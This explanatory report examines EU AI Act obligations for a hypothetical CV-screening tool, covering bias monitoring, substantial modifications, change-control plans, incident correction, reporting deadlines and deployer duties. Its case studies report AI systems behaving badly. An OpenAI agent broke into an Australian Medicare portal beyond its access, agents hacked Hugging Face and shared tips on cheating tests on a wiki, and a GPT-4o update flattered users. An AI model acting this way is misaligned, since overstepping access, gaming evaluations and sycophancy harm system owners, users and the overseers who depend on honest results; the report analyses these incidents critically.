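The law now allows more use of sensitive data to check AI systems for discrimination. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems use such data, including whether an applicant is disabled, to detect and correct bias in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. In this year's amendment, the European Parliament and Council extended the permission to operators of those systems, and to developers and operators of other AI systems, where strictly necessary. An employer can now help to look for bias that arises from its own use of the tool, but it still needs applicants to disclose their disabilities,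 which many won't do.

Analysing private data in aggregate lets staff see patterns across many people without reading any individual record. Rao and colleagues mention Clio, a tool that the AI company Anthropic uses to study how people use its models. The screening company could use a simpler method, in which software on the employer's own computers labels each application with its document type, language and the tool's decision. The software would send the company only the totals, leaving out any group of fewer than 50 people.

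Totals of rejected scans could reveal the fault without anyone at the company opening a CV. If applicants who send scans are as well qualified as the others, the tool should reject 20% of them. It wrongly rejects another 5%, so the totals would show 25%. In a week with 700 scans, the company would see 175 rejections instead of the expected 140, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

Nobody can tell from the totals which rejections were wrong, or whether people who send scans really are less qualified. Someone has to open some of the certificates to find out, and the employer's recruiters could do this and report only the result. Larger groups protect people better but also hide more problems, such as one that affects 12 applicants a week from a small country and so falls below the limit of 50. Clio has a comparable weakness because, according to the Clio paper, it cannot definitively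 establish what a user intended.

### When a change requires a new assessment

According to the AI Act definition published by the European Commission, a change to a high-risk system after release is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions. First, the developer must not have foreseen or planned the change in the initial conformity assessment, the procedure by which a developer shows that a system meets the high-risk requirements. Second, the change must either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the developer assessed the system.

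The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if only the system's current users will keep using it. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes do not count as substantial if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The wording cited here predates the Digital Omnibus, which amended the article.

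The Act's preamble is slightly stricter than its definition. The European Commission's *Recital 128* calls for a new assessment whenever a change, such as a new operating system or software architecture, "may affect" compliance. The definition covers only changes that do affect it. A cautious developer will follow the preamble, because developers can't know whether compliance has suffered until they have tested the changed system.

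Under Article 43, developers of recruitment tools carry out the assessment themselves, without an outside body. A reassessment can also take less work than the first assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that under the EU's general guide to product rules, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected.

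CERRE applies the test to a recruitment system and finds many cases unclear. It wants routine updates to stay outside the rules, so that developers aren't afraid to improve their products. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which are among the members that provided support or input for the series, would benefit from that reading. The argument still has some merit, because a company that must reassess its tool after every repair may put off repairs. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the question.

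### Four changes to the screening tool

Suppose the company retrains its model every three months on recent applications. If the initial assessment described this and set limits for the results, a retrained version within those limits is not a substantial modification. If the assessment did not mention retraining, whether the new version is a substantial modification depends on how the retraining changed the model. Average accuracy is a poor guide, because the new version might cut wrongful rejections from five a day to three yet make more mistakes about women than the old one did. The company needs to test the model's performance for each group before it can claim that compliance is unaffected.

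Strictly, the exemption for systems that continue to learn covers software that adapts automatically, so it may not cover a model that staff retrain by hand. This limit matters less because the definition of a substantial modification already excludes any change the developer planned in the initial assessment.

Replacing the underlying language model is riskier than retraining it. CERRE considers a supplier that swaps in a newer model and significantly changes the system's accuracy, and concludes that the result depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such a swap. A sentence like "we may update the model from time to time" should not count as anticipating it. The company's 10,000 clean results came from the old model and are weak evidence about the new one. Unless the company planned both the swap and the tests that the replacement must pass, it should treat the tool as a new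 system.

The company also has to know when the model has changed. CERRE notes that the Act largely does not specify how companies in a supply chain should tell each other about modifications. The contract with the model's supplier should therefore require the supplier to give notice of changes and to keep the old version available until the company has finished testing the new one.

A new tool or data connection can change a system's risks even if the model stays the same. If the company connects its tool to a public register of licences, the tool may correct some misread certificates but may also reject people whose names the register spells differently. If the company lets the tool send rejection letters by itself, recruiters lose their last chance to catch a mistake. Either change could affect accuracy or human oversight, which the high-risk requirements cover, so it probably needs a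 new assessment if it was unplanned.

A change to one AI system can also affect others connected to it. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second program uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to warn nurses that a patient is getting worse. The first program's developer makes a planned update that improves its accuracy for elderly patients. Its scores now mean something slightly different, so the warning program may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. No single developer has made a substantial modification, but the patients face a new risk. The Act's requirement to analyse interactions with other AI systems is the best available answer, but it works only if the hospital tells each developer what their program is connected to.

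A new use is the clearest case of a substantial modification. In another of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a system to screen applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to evaluate its own staff for promotion, feeds in attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. This is probably a substantial modification, and because the retailer made it, the retailer takes on the developer's duties.

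Extending the system from shop assistants to every job the retailer advertises is harder to classify because the purpose is still recruitment. The developer should check whether its tests cover the new jobs. If it tested how the system handles forklift licences and the customer now uses it to screen surgeons, the old results don't apply. The developer should also check its advertising, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the developer's sales material. A brochure that recommends the tool for deciding which staff to promote can change that purpose even if the code stays the same.

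Several minor updates can together amount to a substantial modification, and CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check for this. Developers can do this without waiting for a rule by comparing each new version with both the previous one and the one they first assessed.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, already lets manufacturers submit an optional predetermined change control plan with an application to sell a device. The plan sets out changes the manufacturer intends to make later. Once the FDA has authorised both the device and the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The current guidance for AI-enabled devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

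*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale, 2025), an FDA presentation on the previous version, explains what a plan contains. The manufacturer describes each change it intends to make. It then sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the new version and release the update, and what results the new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

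The FDA wants a manufacturer's plan for future changes to cover a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and the device must keep its intended use. Paulsen and colleagues give the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows the manufacturer to make detection faster as long as accuracy stays above a set level. A retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate needs no new application, but a version for a different dose of the imaging drug does, because the plan didn't include that change. Changing the plan generally requires a new application too.

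For the second version of Fibresolve, the developers added the patient's age, sex and lung capacity to the analysis of the scan. They kept the first version for patients whose data were incomplete. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, some of whom work for the manufacturer, tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan required the new version to be no more than ten percentage points worse than the first.

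The share of cases detected rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, and the share of other patients correctly cleared rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. The new version easily passed, but it detected only three more patients. The study therefore shows that the update did no serious damage, but not whether it helped. Data collection also ended in 2018, so the hospitals still need to monitor how the software performs on patients today.

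Comparing every update with the version the FDA originally authorised prevents small losses from adding up. If a manufacturer compared each update only with the last one, three updates in a row could each lose almost ten points and still pass, for a total loss of nearly 30.

Few manufacturers used the plans at first. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 had one, or about 17%. The FDA issued its final guidance only in December of that year, so the share may since have grown.

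The screening company could write a similar plan, narrow enough for an inspector to check: "Every three months we may retrain the document reader on new certificates of the types it already handles. We will release the new version only if it reads 300 new scans without an error and treats men and women at least as equally as the version we first assessed. Otherwise we will keep the current version."

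Under the AI Act, the developer of a recruitment tool assesses its own system, so it writes its own list of changes exempt from reassessment, and no inspector has to approve that list in advance. In the United States, the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan for changes to a device before the device goes on sale, and can refuse the plan while authorising the device. CERRE notes that developers under the AI Act can choose how broadly to define their first assessment. A developer could therefore list almost every change it can imagine and rarely have to reassess anything. The American rule that each change must be specific and testable is a sensible limit for European developers to adopt and for authorities to expect.

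### Retiring the system

Eventually the company will stop supporting the tool, perhaps because the supplier has discontinued the language model or because monitoring costs more than the remaining customers pay. If the company can no longer afford to look for wrongful rejections, it should retire the tool instead of leaving it to run unmonitored.

Customers can keep using an AI system after its developer stops selling it. The European Commission defines a withdrawal as stopping a system from being supplied, and a recall as returning it to the developer, taking it out of service or disabling it. The company's duty to monitor lasts for the system's lifetime, so if the company stops selling the tool in March and forty employers use it until December, somebody has to keep checking rejections until then.

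Before a hiring tool is shut down, employers need enough notice to hire recruiters or to test a replacement, which is a new system with its own faults. They also need to finish or export open applications and find out which other programs depend on the tool. For example, a scheduling program that stops receiving the tool's results might stop inviting applicants to interviews.

The company should then disable the tool's access to the employers' systems, since nobody will fix its security weaknesses. It should delete personal data it no longer needs, but not all of it on the last day. Someone the tool rejects that day may complain weeks later, and the company can investigate only if it still has the extracted text, the version of the model and a person who answers complaints.

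## Correcting, withdrawing and reporting after something goes wrong

Suppose a reviewer at the screening company opens a rejected applicant's certificate and finds the forklift licence that the tool reported as missing. The company has confirmed one mistake but doesn't know how many others there are, and the tool will reject another 20,000 people in the next 24 hours.

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues proposed a four-stage response adapted from cybersecurity. Preparation covers the plan, the switches and the contracts. During monitoring and analysis, staff look for faults and pass serious ones to someone who can act. During execution, they apply a correction, alert the people concerned and start the fallback. During recovery and follow-up, they repair the system, restore it safely and learn from the incident. The proposal addresses catastrophes caused by the most capable models, such as events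 that kill millions of people, but the same sequence suits a hiring tool equally well.

### From one bad rejection to a repaired tool

The reviewer first has to find out whether the mistake is a one-off. The certificate was a scan, so the reviewer compares each of that day's other scans, about 100 of them, with the text the tool extracted. This takes a little over three hours. If the tool misreads 1 scan in 20, the chance of finding no errors among 100 is less than 1%, so the check will almost certainly show that the mistake is not a one-off.

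The company should contain the fault before anyone understands the cause. It switches off automatic rejections for scans, and recruiters read those documents themselves. How much evidence the company needs for this depends on how much work a false alarm would create. Switching off rejections for scans needlessly would give recruiters three or four extra hours of reading a day across all customers, so a reasonable suspicion is enough. Switching off every automatic rejection would create enough work for 83 full-time recruiters, so the company should want better evidence before asking for that. Before anyone changes the model, staff save a copy of it, along with the logs and the misread files, because a repair can destroy evidence of what went wrong.

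The head of quality, named in the plan, then chooses a lasting correction. The company could leave scans to recruiters permanently, return to an earlier version, repair the document reader or withdraw the tool. Returning to an earlier version helps only if that version read scans better, which the company has to test. A repaired reader should process about 300 new scans without an error before the company turns automatic rejections back on.

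Employers need to hear about the fault on the day it is contained, because their recruiters have to do the extra reading. Later they need a list of the applicants the tool wrongly rejected, so they can reconsider anyone who applied for a job that is still open.

The last step is to investigate the failure and update the risk assessment. The engineers may find that the reader fails on faint print. It would be more useful to find that the 10,000 test applications included only about ten scans, too few to be likely to reveal the fault. The updated assessment should list scans as a risk and identify any other types of document that were rare in the test, which might include handwritten certificates or foreign diplomas.

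### How many people a slow response harms

Suppose the company takes two days to decide on a correction and apply it. The tool wrongly rejects five people a day, and random review takes an average of 20 days to find the first of them, so the expected number of wrongful rejections before the correction is

5 × (20 + 2) = 110.

The automated detector finds the first one after about six hours, or a quarter of a day:

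5 × (0.25 + 2) ≈ 11.

| Time from discovery to correction | Wrongly rejected with random review | Wrongly rejected with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 101 | 2 |
| 2 days | 110 | 11 |
| 1 week | 135 | 36 |
| 30 days | 250 | 151 |

With random review, about 100 of the 110 people lose out before anyone at the company knows of the fault, so a faster decision hardly helps. With the detector, about 10 of the 11 lose out while the company decides what to do. A company that buys a good detector but keeps a month-long approval process has wasted most of what it spent on the detector. The quickest way to get close to the results in the four-hour row is to contain the fault first and repair it afterwards.

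The company also has to find the people it has already harmed. Applicants send about 2,200 scans in 22 days, and the tool rejects about 550 of them. Checking those rejections at two minutes each takes about 18 hours and should turn up all 110 wrongful ones.

### From one blocked user to full shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues sort corrections into five groups. The costs in the table are illustrations.

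| Correction | What the developer can do | What it costs users |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on particular users | Block individuals or groups, or keep access only for an approved list | Blocked users lose the service, including any the developer blocks by mistake |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of requests, users or connected applications | Work slows down, and some automated products stop working |
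| Limits on capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can handle at once, stop users retraining it, restrict what it can do unprompted | Legitimate work suffers; a filter against dangerous biology may also block a vaccine researcher |
| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut links to other software | A hospital may have to find another system |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, power it off, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review | Everything built on the model stops at once |

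Developers can combine these measures. For the misread scans, the screening company needs to remove only one feature. Capping the number of applications would be a poor choice, because halving it would still leave two or three wrongful rejections a day and give recruiters 50,000 applications to read.

Developers can't always make a narrow correction. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a scenario in which attackers use a leaked model to get round a stronger model's filters. The stronger model's developer considers keeping access for approved customers, but concludes that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. It therefore shuts everyone out and moves safety-critical customers to weaker models or human operators.

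O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break customers' products, drive those customers to competitors and, in some industries, cause deaths. They point out that nuclear reactors, stock exchanges and lifts all have emergency stops. But engineers design reactors to stop in a safe state, while a hospital that relies on a model to triage emergency patients can safely stop using it only if staff can still triage them without it.

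The 2023 proposal by O'Brien and colleagues was not binding, but companies and legislators have since adopted parts of it. The AI Act, passed in 2024, makes correction a legal duty for high-risk systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on critical safety incidents that covers detection and triage, investigation and response, and external reporting. Legislators and OpenAI may not have taken these ideas from O'Brien and colleagues, who were adapting established practice.

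They also wanted developers, standards bodies and policymakers to agree on one approach for the whole industry, but that has not happened, at least for disclosure. In September 2026, OpenAI argued that AI companies have no shared standard for disclosing unintended behaviour by their models (Fortune, 2026). Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that existing reporting processes are also not good enough for understanding incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks through other software, and that structured information such as users' prompts would help explain the causes.

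### The duty to correct

Article 20 of the AI Act applies when the developer of a high-risk system believes, or has reason to believe, that the system does not meet the Act's requirements. The developer must immediately make the system comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, operators. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the developer must also investigate the causes immediately and inform the authorities.

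The words "has reason to consider" cover a company that has the evidence and ignores it. If the detector has flagged the same kind of scan forty times and nobody has opened the alerts, the company can hardly claim it didn't know.

However, the duty depends on whether the system breaks the Act's requirements, and a system can cause harm without breaking them. The screening company accepted up to ten wrongful rejections a day, and its tool makes five. If the company disclosed that error rate to its customers, it could argue that the tool performs as promised and needs no correction. The argument is weaker for applicants who send scans, since they face a 5% chance of wrongful rejection, and it would be weaker still if those applicants were mostly older or foreign. The company would be foolish to rely on this argument when containing the fault takes recruiters less than four hours a day.

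### What starts the reporting clock

Article 73 also requires developers to report serious incidents to the authorities. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* reproduces the definition, which covers events where an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harms including death; serious damage to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

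The time limits run from when the developer becomes aware of the incident. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives the general limit as 15 days. The limit is 10 days if the system may have caused a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or the disruption of critical infrastructure. These are maximums, and in the general case Article 73 requires the report as soon as the developer has established that the system caused the incident or probably did.

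A "widespread infringement" is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. A recruitment tool sold across Europe could cause one without injuring anyone, so its developer should prepare for the two-day reporting deadline as well as the 15-day one.

Article 73's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of an incident, so on one reading it can start when the employer finds out. If an employer learned of an incident on a Monday and told the screening company on the Friday of the following week, the company would have four days left to report it. Employers have their own duty to pass on this information, but the company should still write a one-day limit for doing so into its contracts. It should also record when each complaint arrives, since it may later have to show when it first knew of an incident.

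The company has to find out who sends scans before it can decide whether to report the misreadings as a serious incident. According to Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance treats an indirect link as sufficient and gives the example of a discriminatory selection procedure that puts qualified applicants at a disadvantage. A random misreading is unfair but may not be discriminatory. If most scans come from people with foreign diplomas, though, the fault could amount to indirect discrimination.

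Article 73 lets developers send an incomplete initial report and supply the rest later, and does not list what the initial report must contain. The screening company might write: "On 4 March we found that our tool misreads some scanned certificates and rejects qualified applicants. We have confirmed five cases from one day. At 4 p.m. we stopped automatic rejections of scans. We do not yet know how many people the fault has affected, or whether it affects some nationalities more than others. We will report again by 15 March."

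The developer must then investigate promptly. Latham & Watkins note that the developer must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the incident. The company can still meet its duty to correct immediately by switching off automatic rejections, which leaves the document reader unchanged. It can then save a copy of the reader and notify the authority before repairing it.

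The Commission published its draft guidance and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December 2026. After this summer's amendment to the Act, the Latvian central bank's page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* still described the guidance as a draft. The page gives the reporting duty the same start dates as the other high-risk rules. Developers can use the draft to prepare, but its examples may change.

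### How OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before releasing the update. Its standard test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the favourable results against these testers' concerns. It released the update on the strength of the results, and later called this "the wrong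 call".

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked useful but combined badly. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. This weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. Like the thumbs-up reward, the trial relied on what users liked, and people often like agreement. Such a trial is unlikely to reveal that the training rewarded the wrong thing.

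The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored the results for two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

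The correction was fast and sensibly ordered, with a partial remedy first and a full one the next day. OpenAI could do this because it still had the old version and controlled the servers. But it had released the update to everyone before its two days of monitoring. If it had paused at 10% of users over the weekend, far fewer people would have received the bad advice.

OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception and sycophancy block a release even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. These commitments address what went wrong, but they come from the company's own account, which was written within days of the rollback and so can't show whether OpenAI kept them.

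### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages presented to parliament in November. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards typical of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent turned to the portal after failing to get non-public data from another agency.

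OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
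|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach by this date, after reviewing billions of agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) counts one day more because it measures from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

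Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had accessed only aggregated statistics, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He called the delay utterly unacceptable. These judgements are compatible because, for 83 days after the breach, the portal had a vulnerability that its owner did not know about and anyone else might have found. OpenAI knew for at least 29 of those days and did not tell the agency.

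The AI Act's reporting rules did not apply to this case, but their 15-day limit, counted from 12 August, would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. The limit would not have shortened the first 54 days of the delay, when OpenAI had not yet found the breach; only better monitoring could have done that.

The Australian side also lost time. OpenAI emailed its warning to an address for public reports of security weaknesses, which Services Australia checked once a day. The email went unread for almost 36 hours, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard of the breach. A developer whose agents can reach other organisations' computers should report a break-in by phone as well as in writing, and government agencies should provide a phone number for these reports.

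White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that an OpenAI executive, Jason Kwon, apologised to Australian parliamentarians in October and described new internal measures.

OpenAI had been much faster to disclose that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had followed its procedure for security incidents and disclosed that breach publicly "the very next day". It had historically treated misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, largely as a research question to address in publications. How quickly outsiders hear of an incident may therefore depend on which team handles it.

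### Reasons to stay quiet, and what might change them

O'Brien and colleagues expect reputational, financial and legal consequences to discourage developers from correcting their systems. Competition makes this worse, because a company that withdraws a model over a suspected problem may lose customers to a rival that ignores the same warning.

Reporting an incident also carries risks for the developer. Latham & Watkins write that reports often lead to regulatory action, that authorities may order measures such as a recall or a sales ban within seven days, and that affected users may sue. Under the Act, failing to report can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A screening company with a turnover of €10 million would risk a fine of at most €300,000, which could be less than it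 would lose if two large employers cancelled their contracts.

Because the deadline for reporting a problem starts when the developer learns of it, developers have some reason not to look. The duty to monitor is supposed to prevent this, but it works only if authorities check whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts.

To offset these incentives, O'Brien and colleagues suggest regulation, industry standards and financial incentives. A binding rule works best against competitive pressure, since every rival must follow it. It works less well against concealment, because a rejected applicant rarely knows that an AI system made a mistake, and authorities can't punish failures they don't know about.

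Confidentiality would make reporting less embarrassing. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers report to authorities rather than the public, according to TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. But the people affected then learn nothing unless someone tells them separately, so the owner of a breached server or a wrongly rejected applicant should still be told, even if the press is not.

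Voluntary disclosure can cover events that the law leaves out. In one case, OpenAI's agents used a wiki as a message board for tips on cheating in the company's tests. TNW argues that such misbehaviour, without a security incident or measurable harm, does not fit the code's reporting categories. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the company was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. Voluntary schemes are weak because the company decides what to disclose and has the most to lose from disclosing the worst cases.

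The AI Act gives developers one direct reason to come forward. When authorities set a fine, they must consider whether the company reported its own infringement and what it did to limit the harm. If authorities set much lower fines for companies that did both, and publish examples, the screening company's lawyers will have an argument for sending the first report before they know everything.

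## What organisations that buy or run an AI system must do

An employer that adopts the CV-screening tool needs its own risk assessment, because its applicants, staff and procedures differ from those the developer tested. For example, if a supermarket chain receives 40,000 applications a year, the tool's average failure rate of 1 in 20,000 implies that it would wrongly reject two applicants a year. But the chain hires many people who trained abroad, and 1 in 50 of its applicants sends a scanned certificate, compared with 1 in 1,000 across all employers that use the tool. The tool misreads 1 scan in 20, so it would wrongly reject 40 of the 800 applicants who send scans each year.

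The developer can't know this unless the chain tells it. Before signing the contract, the chain can test the tool on 60 of its old scanned certificates, which gives it about a 95% chance of finding the fault.

*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, likewise notes that developers have limited insight into how a particular customer will use a system. The agency's researchers interviewed 38 developers, operators and experts in five countries between summer 2024 and early 2025. None of the developers or operators assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. One operator in recruitment had measured bias by gender and age, which raised awareness but led to no new measures. The sample is small, and the interviews show how organisations behaved before the AI Act's duties applied.

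### Before the first applicant

Article 26 of the AI Act sets out the operator's main duties. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces it from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. This summer's amendment did not change the article.

The chain should first ask when the developer began selling this type of tool in the EU. If sales began before the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027 and the design has not changed significantly since, the exemption for older systems appears to cover private employers as well as the developer. The chain would then have no duties under Article 26, and its protection would depend mostly on its contract and other laws.

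The chain should also ask whether the developer considers the tool high-risk. Developers can exempt some systems from this category if they perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, and FRA found that some people disagreed about how to classify the same system. A tool that rejects applicants does more than prepare a decision, so a developer who claims the exemption should have to explain why it applies. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to help both operators and developers judge this.

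**Documentation.** Operators must follow the system's instructions, so they need to read them before buying, along with the documentation samples that the ethics guidance advises them to request. The developer of a high-risk system must supply information on its accuracy, its performance for particular groups, and uses that could endanger fundamental rights. If the instructions give only an overall accuracy figure, the chain should ask for separate results for scans and foreign diplomas.

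The chain compares how it plans to use the tool with the intended purpose in the instructions. If the developer designed the tool to check formal qualifications, the chain should not use it to judge whether someone would be a good shop manager.

**People.** The operator must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. At the chain, this means recruiters who can open the original certificate and overrule the tool, and who have time to do both. The tool would reject about 8,000 of the chain's applicants a year. At two minutes each, checking them all would take 267 hours, or about an hour per working day, which is manageable for a single employer.

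FRA found that organisations rely heavily on human oversight to reduce risk. It warns that oversight cannot be the only safeguard, partly because people tend to trust a system's output too much. The chain can test its recruiters by occasionally adding to their list an application it knows was wrongly rejected.

Operators of all AI systems already have a separate duty to train staff, which the European Parliament and Council weakened this summer. Operators must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 is stricter about the people who oversee a high-risk system, who must be competent.

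The chain must tell applicants that it is using the tool to assess them. If its own staff can apply for jobs through the tool, it must also inform them and their representatives before it starts using it. Article 26 does not require the notice to mention the tool's weaknesses, but a useful notice would do so: "We use software to check whether applicants have the required qualifications. It sometimes misreads scanned documents. If we reject you, you can ask a recruiter to look at your certificate." By contrast, one operator in education told FRA about a letter assuring parents that the AI's analyses of their children's reading were "completely objective".

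### While the tool is in use

The operator must follow the instructions and, where it controls the input data, make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. For example, if the chain's website shrinks uploaded certificates to save storage, the tool may misread more of them, and the developer could reasonably blame the chain.

The operator must monitor the system as the instructions describe and pass relevant information to the developer. It must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Six months may be too short for a recruitment tool, because an applicant may bring a discrimination claim after that. If the developer of a hosted service holds all the logs, the operator has none to keep unless its contract provides for copies.

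If the chain has reason to think that the tool may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the authority and either the developer or the distributor. Stopping automatic rejections of scans may remove the danger, but the chain should ask the authority whether that is enough, because Article 26 refers to suspending "the use of that system" and does not mention switching off one feature. Suspending the whole tool would leave recruiters with about 110 applications a day, which would take less than four hours to read at two minutes each.

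After a serious incident, the operator must immediately inform the developer first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the developer, it must report the incident itself within the Act's deadlines. The operator therefore needs a phone number for the developer that somebody answers at weekends, and a named employee who can send the report.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

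Some operators must also assess how their use of a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights. Article 27 of the Act requires this of public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt.

A city council that buys the screening tool must carry out this assessment, but the supermarket chain does not have to. A company that runs care homes for the council probably must too, even if it uses the tool only for recruitment, because Article 27 does not limit the duty to systems that deliver the public service. The council must also register its use of the tool in an EU database, and may not use a tool that the developer has not registered.

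One argument for the distinction is that people often can't avoid a public authority, whereas someone rejected by one supermarket can apply to another. This is less convincing when many employers use the same tool, because all of them may wrongly reject an applicant with a faint scan. The chain may also judge far more applicants than a small council does, so it would be sensible for the chain to do the assessment voluntarily. One expert told FRA that many clients already ask for such checks on systems that are not high-risk.

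The assessment has six parts. The council's entries might look like this.

| Required content | The council's entry |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | The tool checks required qualifications for all advertised jobs, and a recruiter confirms each rejection |
| Period and frequency of use | Two years from 1 March, for about 30 applications a day |
| People likely to be affected | All applicants, especially those with foreign diplomas and those who send scans |
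| Specific risks of harm | The tool misreads 1 scan in 20, and most scans come from people with foreign diplomas |
| Human oversight | Two named recruiters compare each rejection with the original certificate and can overrule the tool |
| Measures if the harm occurs | Stop automatic rejections of scans the same day, reopen the affected applications, and answer complaints within five working days |

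The council must finish the assessment before it first uses the tool, while it can still choose another product, restrict the tool to certain jobs or decide against it. All three become harder once it has reassigned the recruiters who used to read applications. The complaint procedure also has to work from the first day, because the first wrongful rejection may happen then.

The council sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, using a template from the Commission's AI Office. It does not need the authority's approval to start using the system. Article 27 does not specify what level of risk is too high, so a council could describe a serious risk accurately and go ahead anyway. FRA recommends a final judgement on whether the remaining risks are acceptable, and the council should record who made it.

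If the council considers that any of the six parts has changed, it must update the assessment. Article 27 sets no schedule for reviews, so the council could miss a change unless it plans its own checks. It could review the assessment every year and also after events such as a new version of the tool or a rise in scans. In similar cases it may reuse an earlier assessment or rely on one by the developer, but it still has to describe the people affected in its own setting.

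Organisations may overlook less obvious rights. In recruitment, the people FRA interviewed focused on discrimination and privacy. None of the developers or operators mentioned the right to engage in work, which a wrongful rejection most directly affects. Several interviewees wanted a template to prompt them, and one who both developed and operated a system complained of "drowning" in well-meaning guidelines and regulations. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, from ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the assessment into five phases and is aimed mainly at public authorities.

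### The data protection impact assessment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a data protection impact assessment when processing personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. The chain and the council probably both need one, whatever the AI Act's timetable. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, so either employer should take legal advice before letting the tool reject anyone without a recruiter's involvement.

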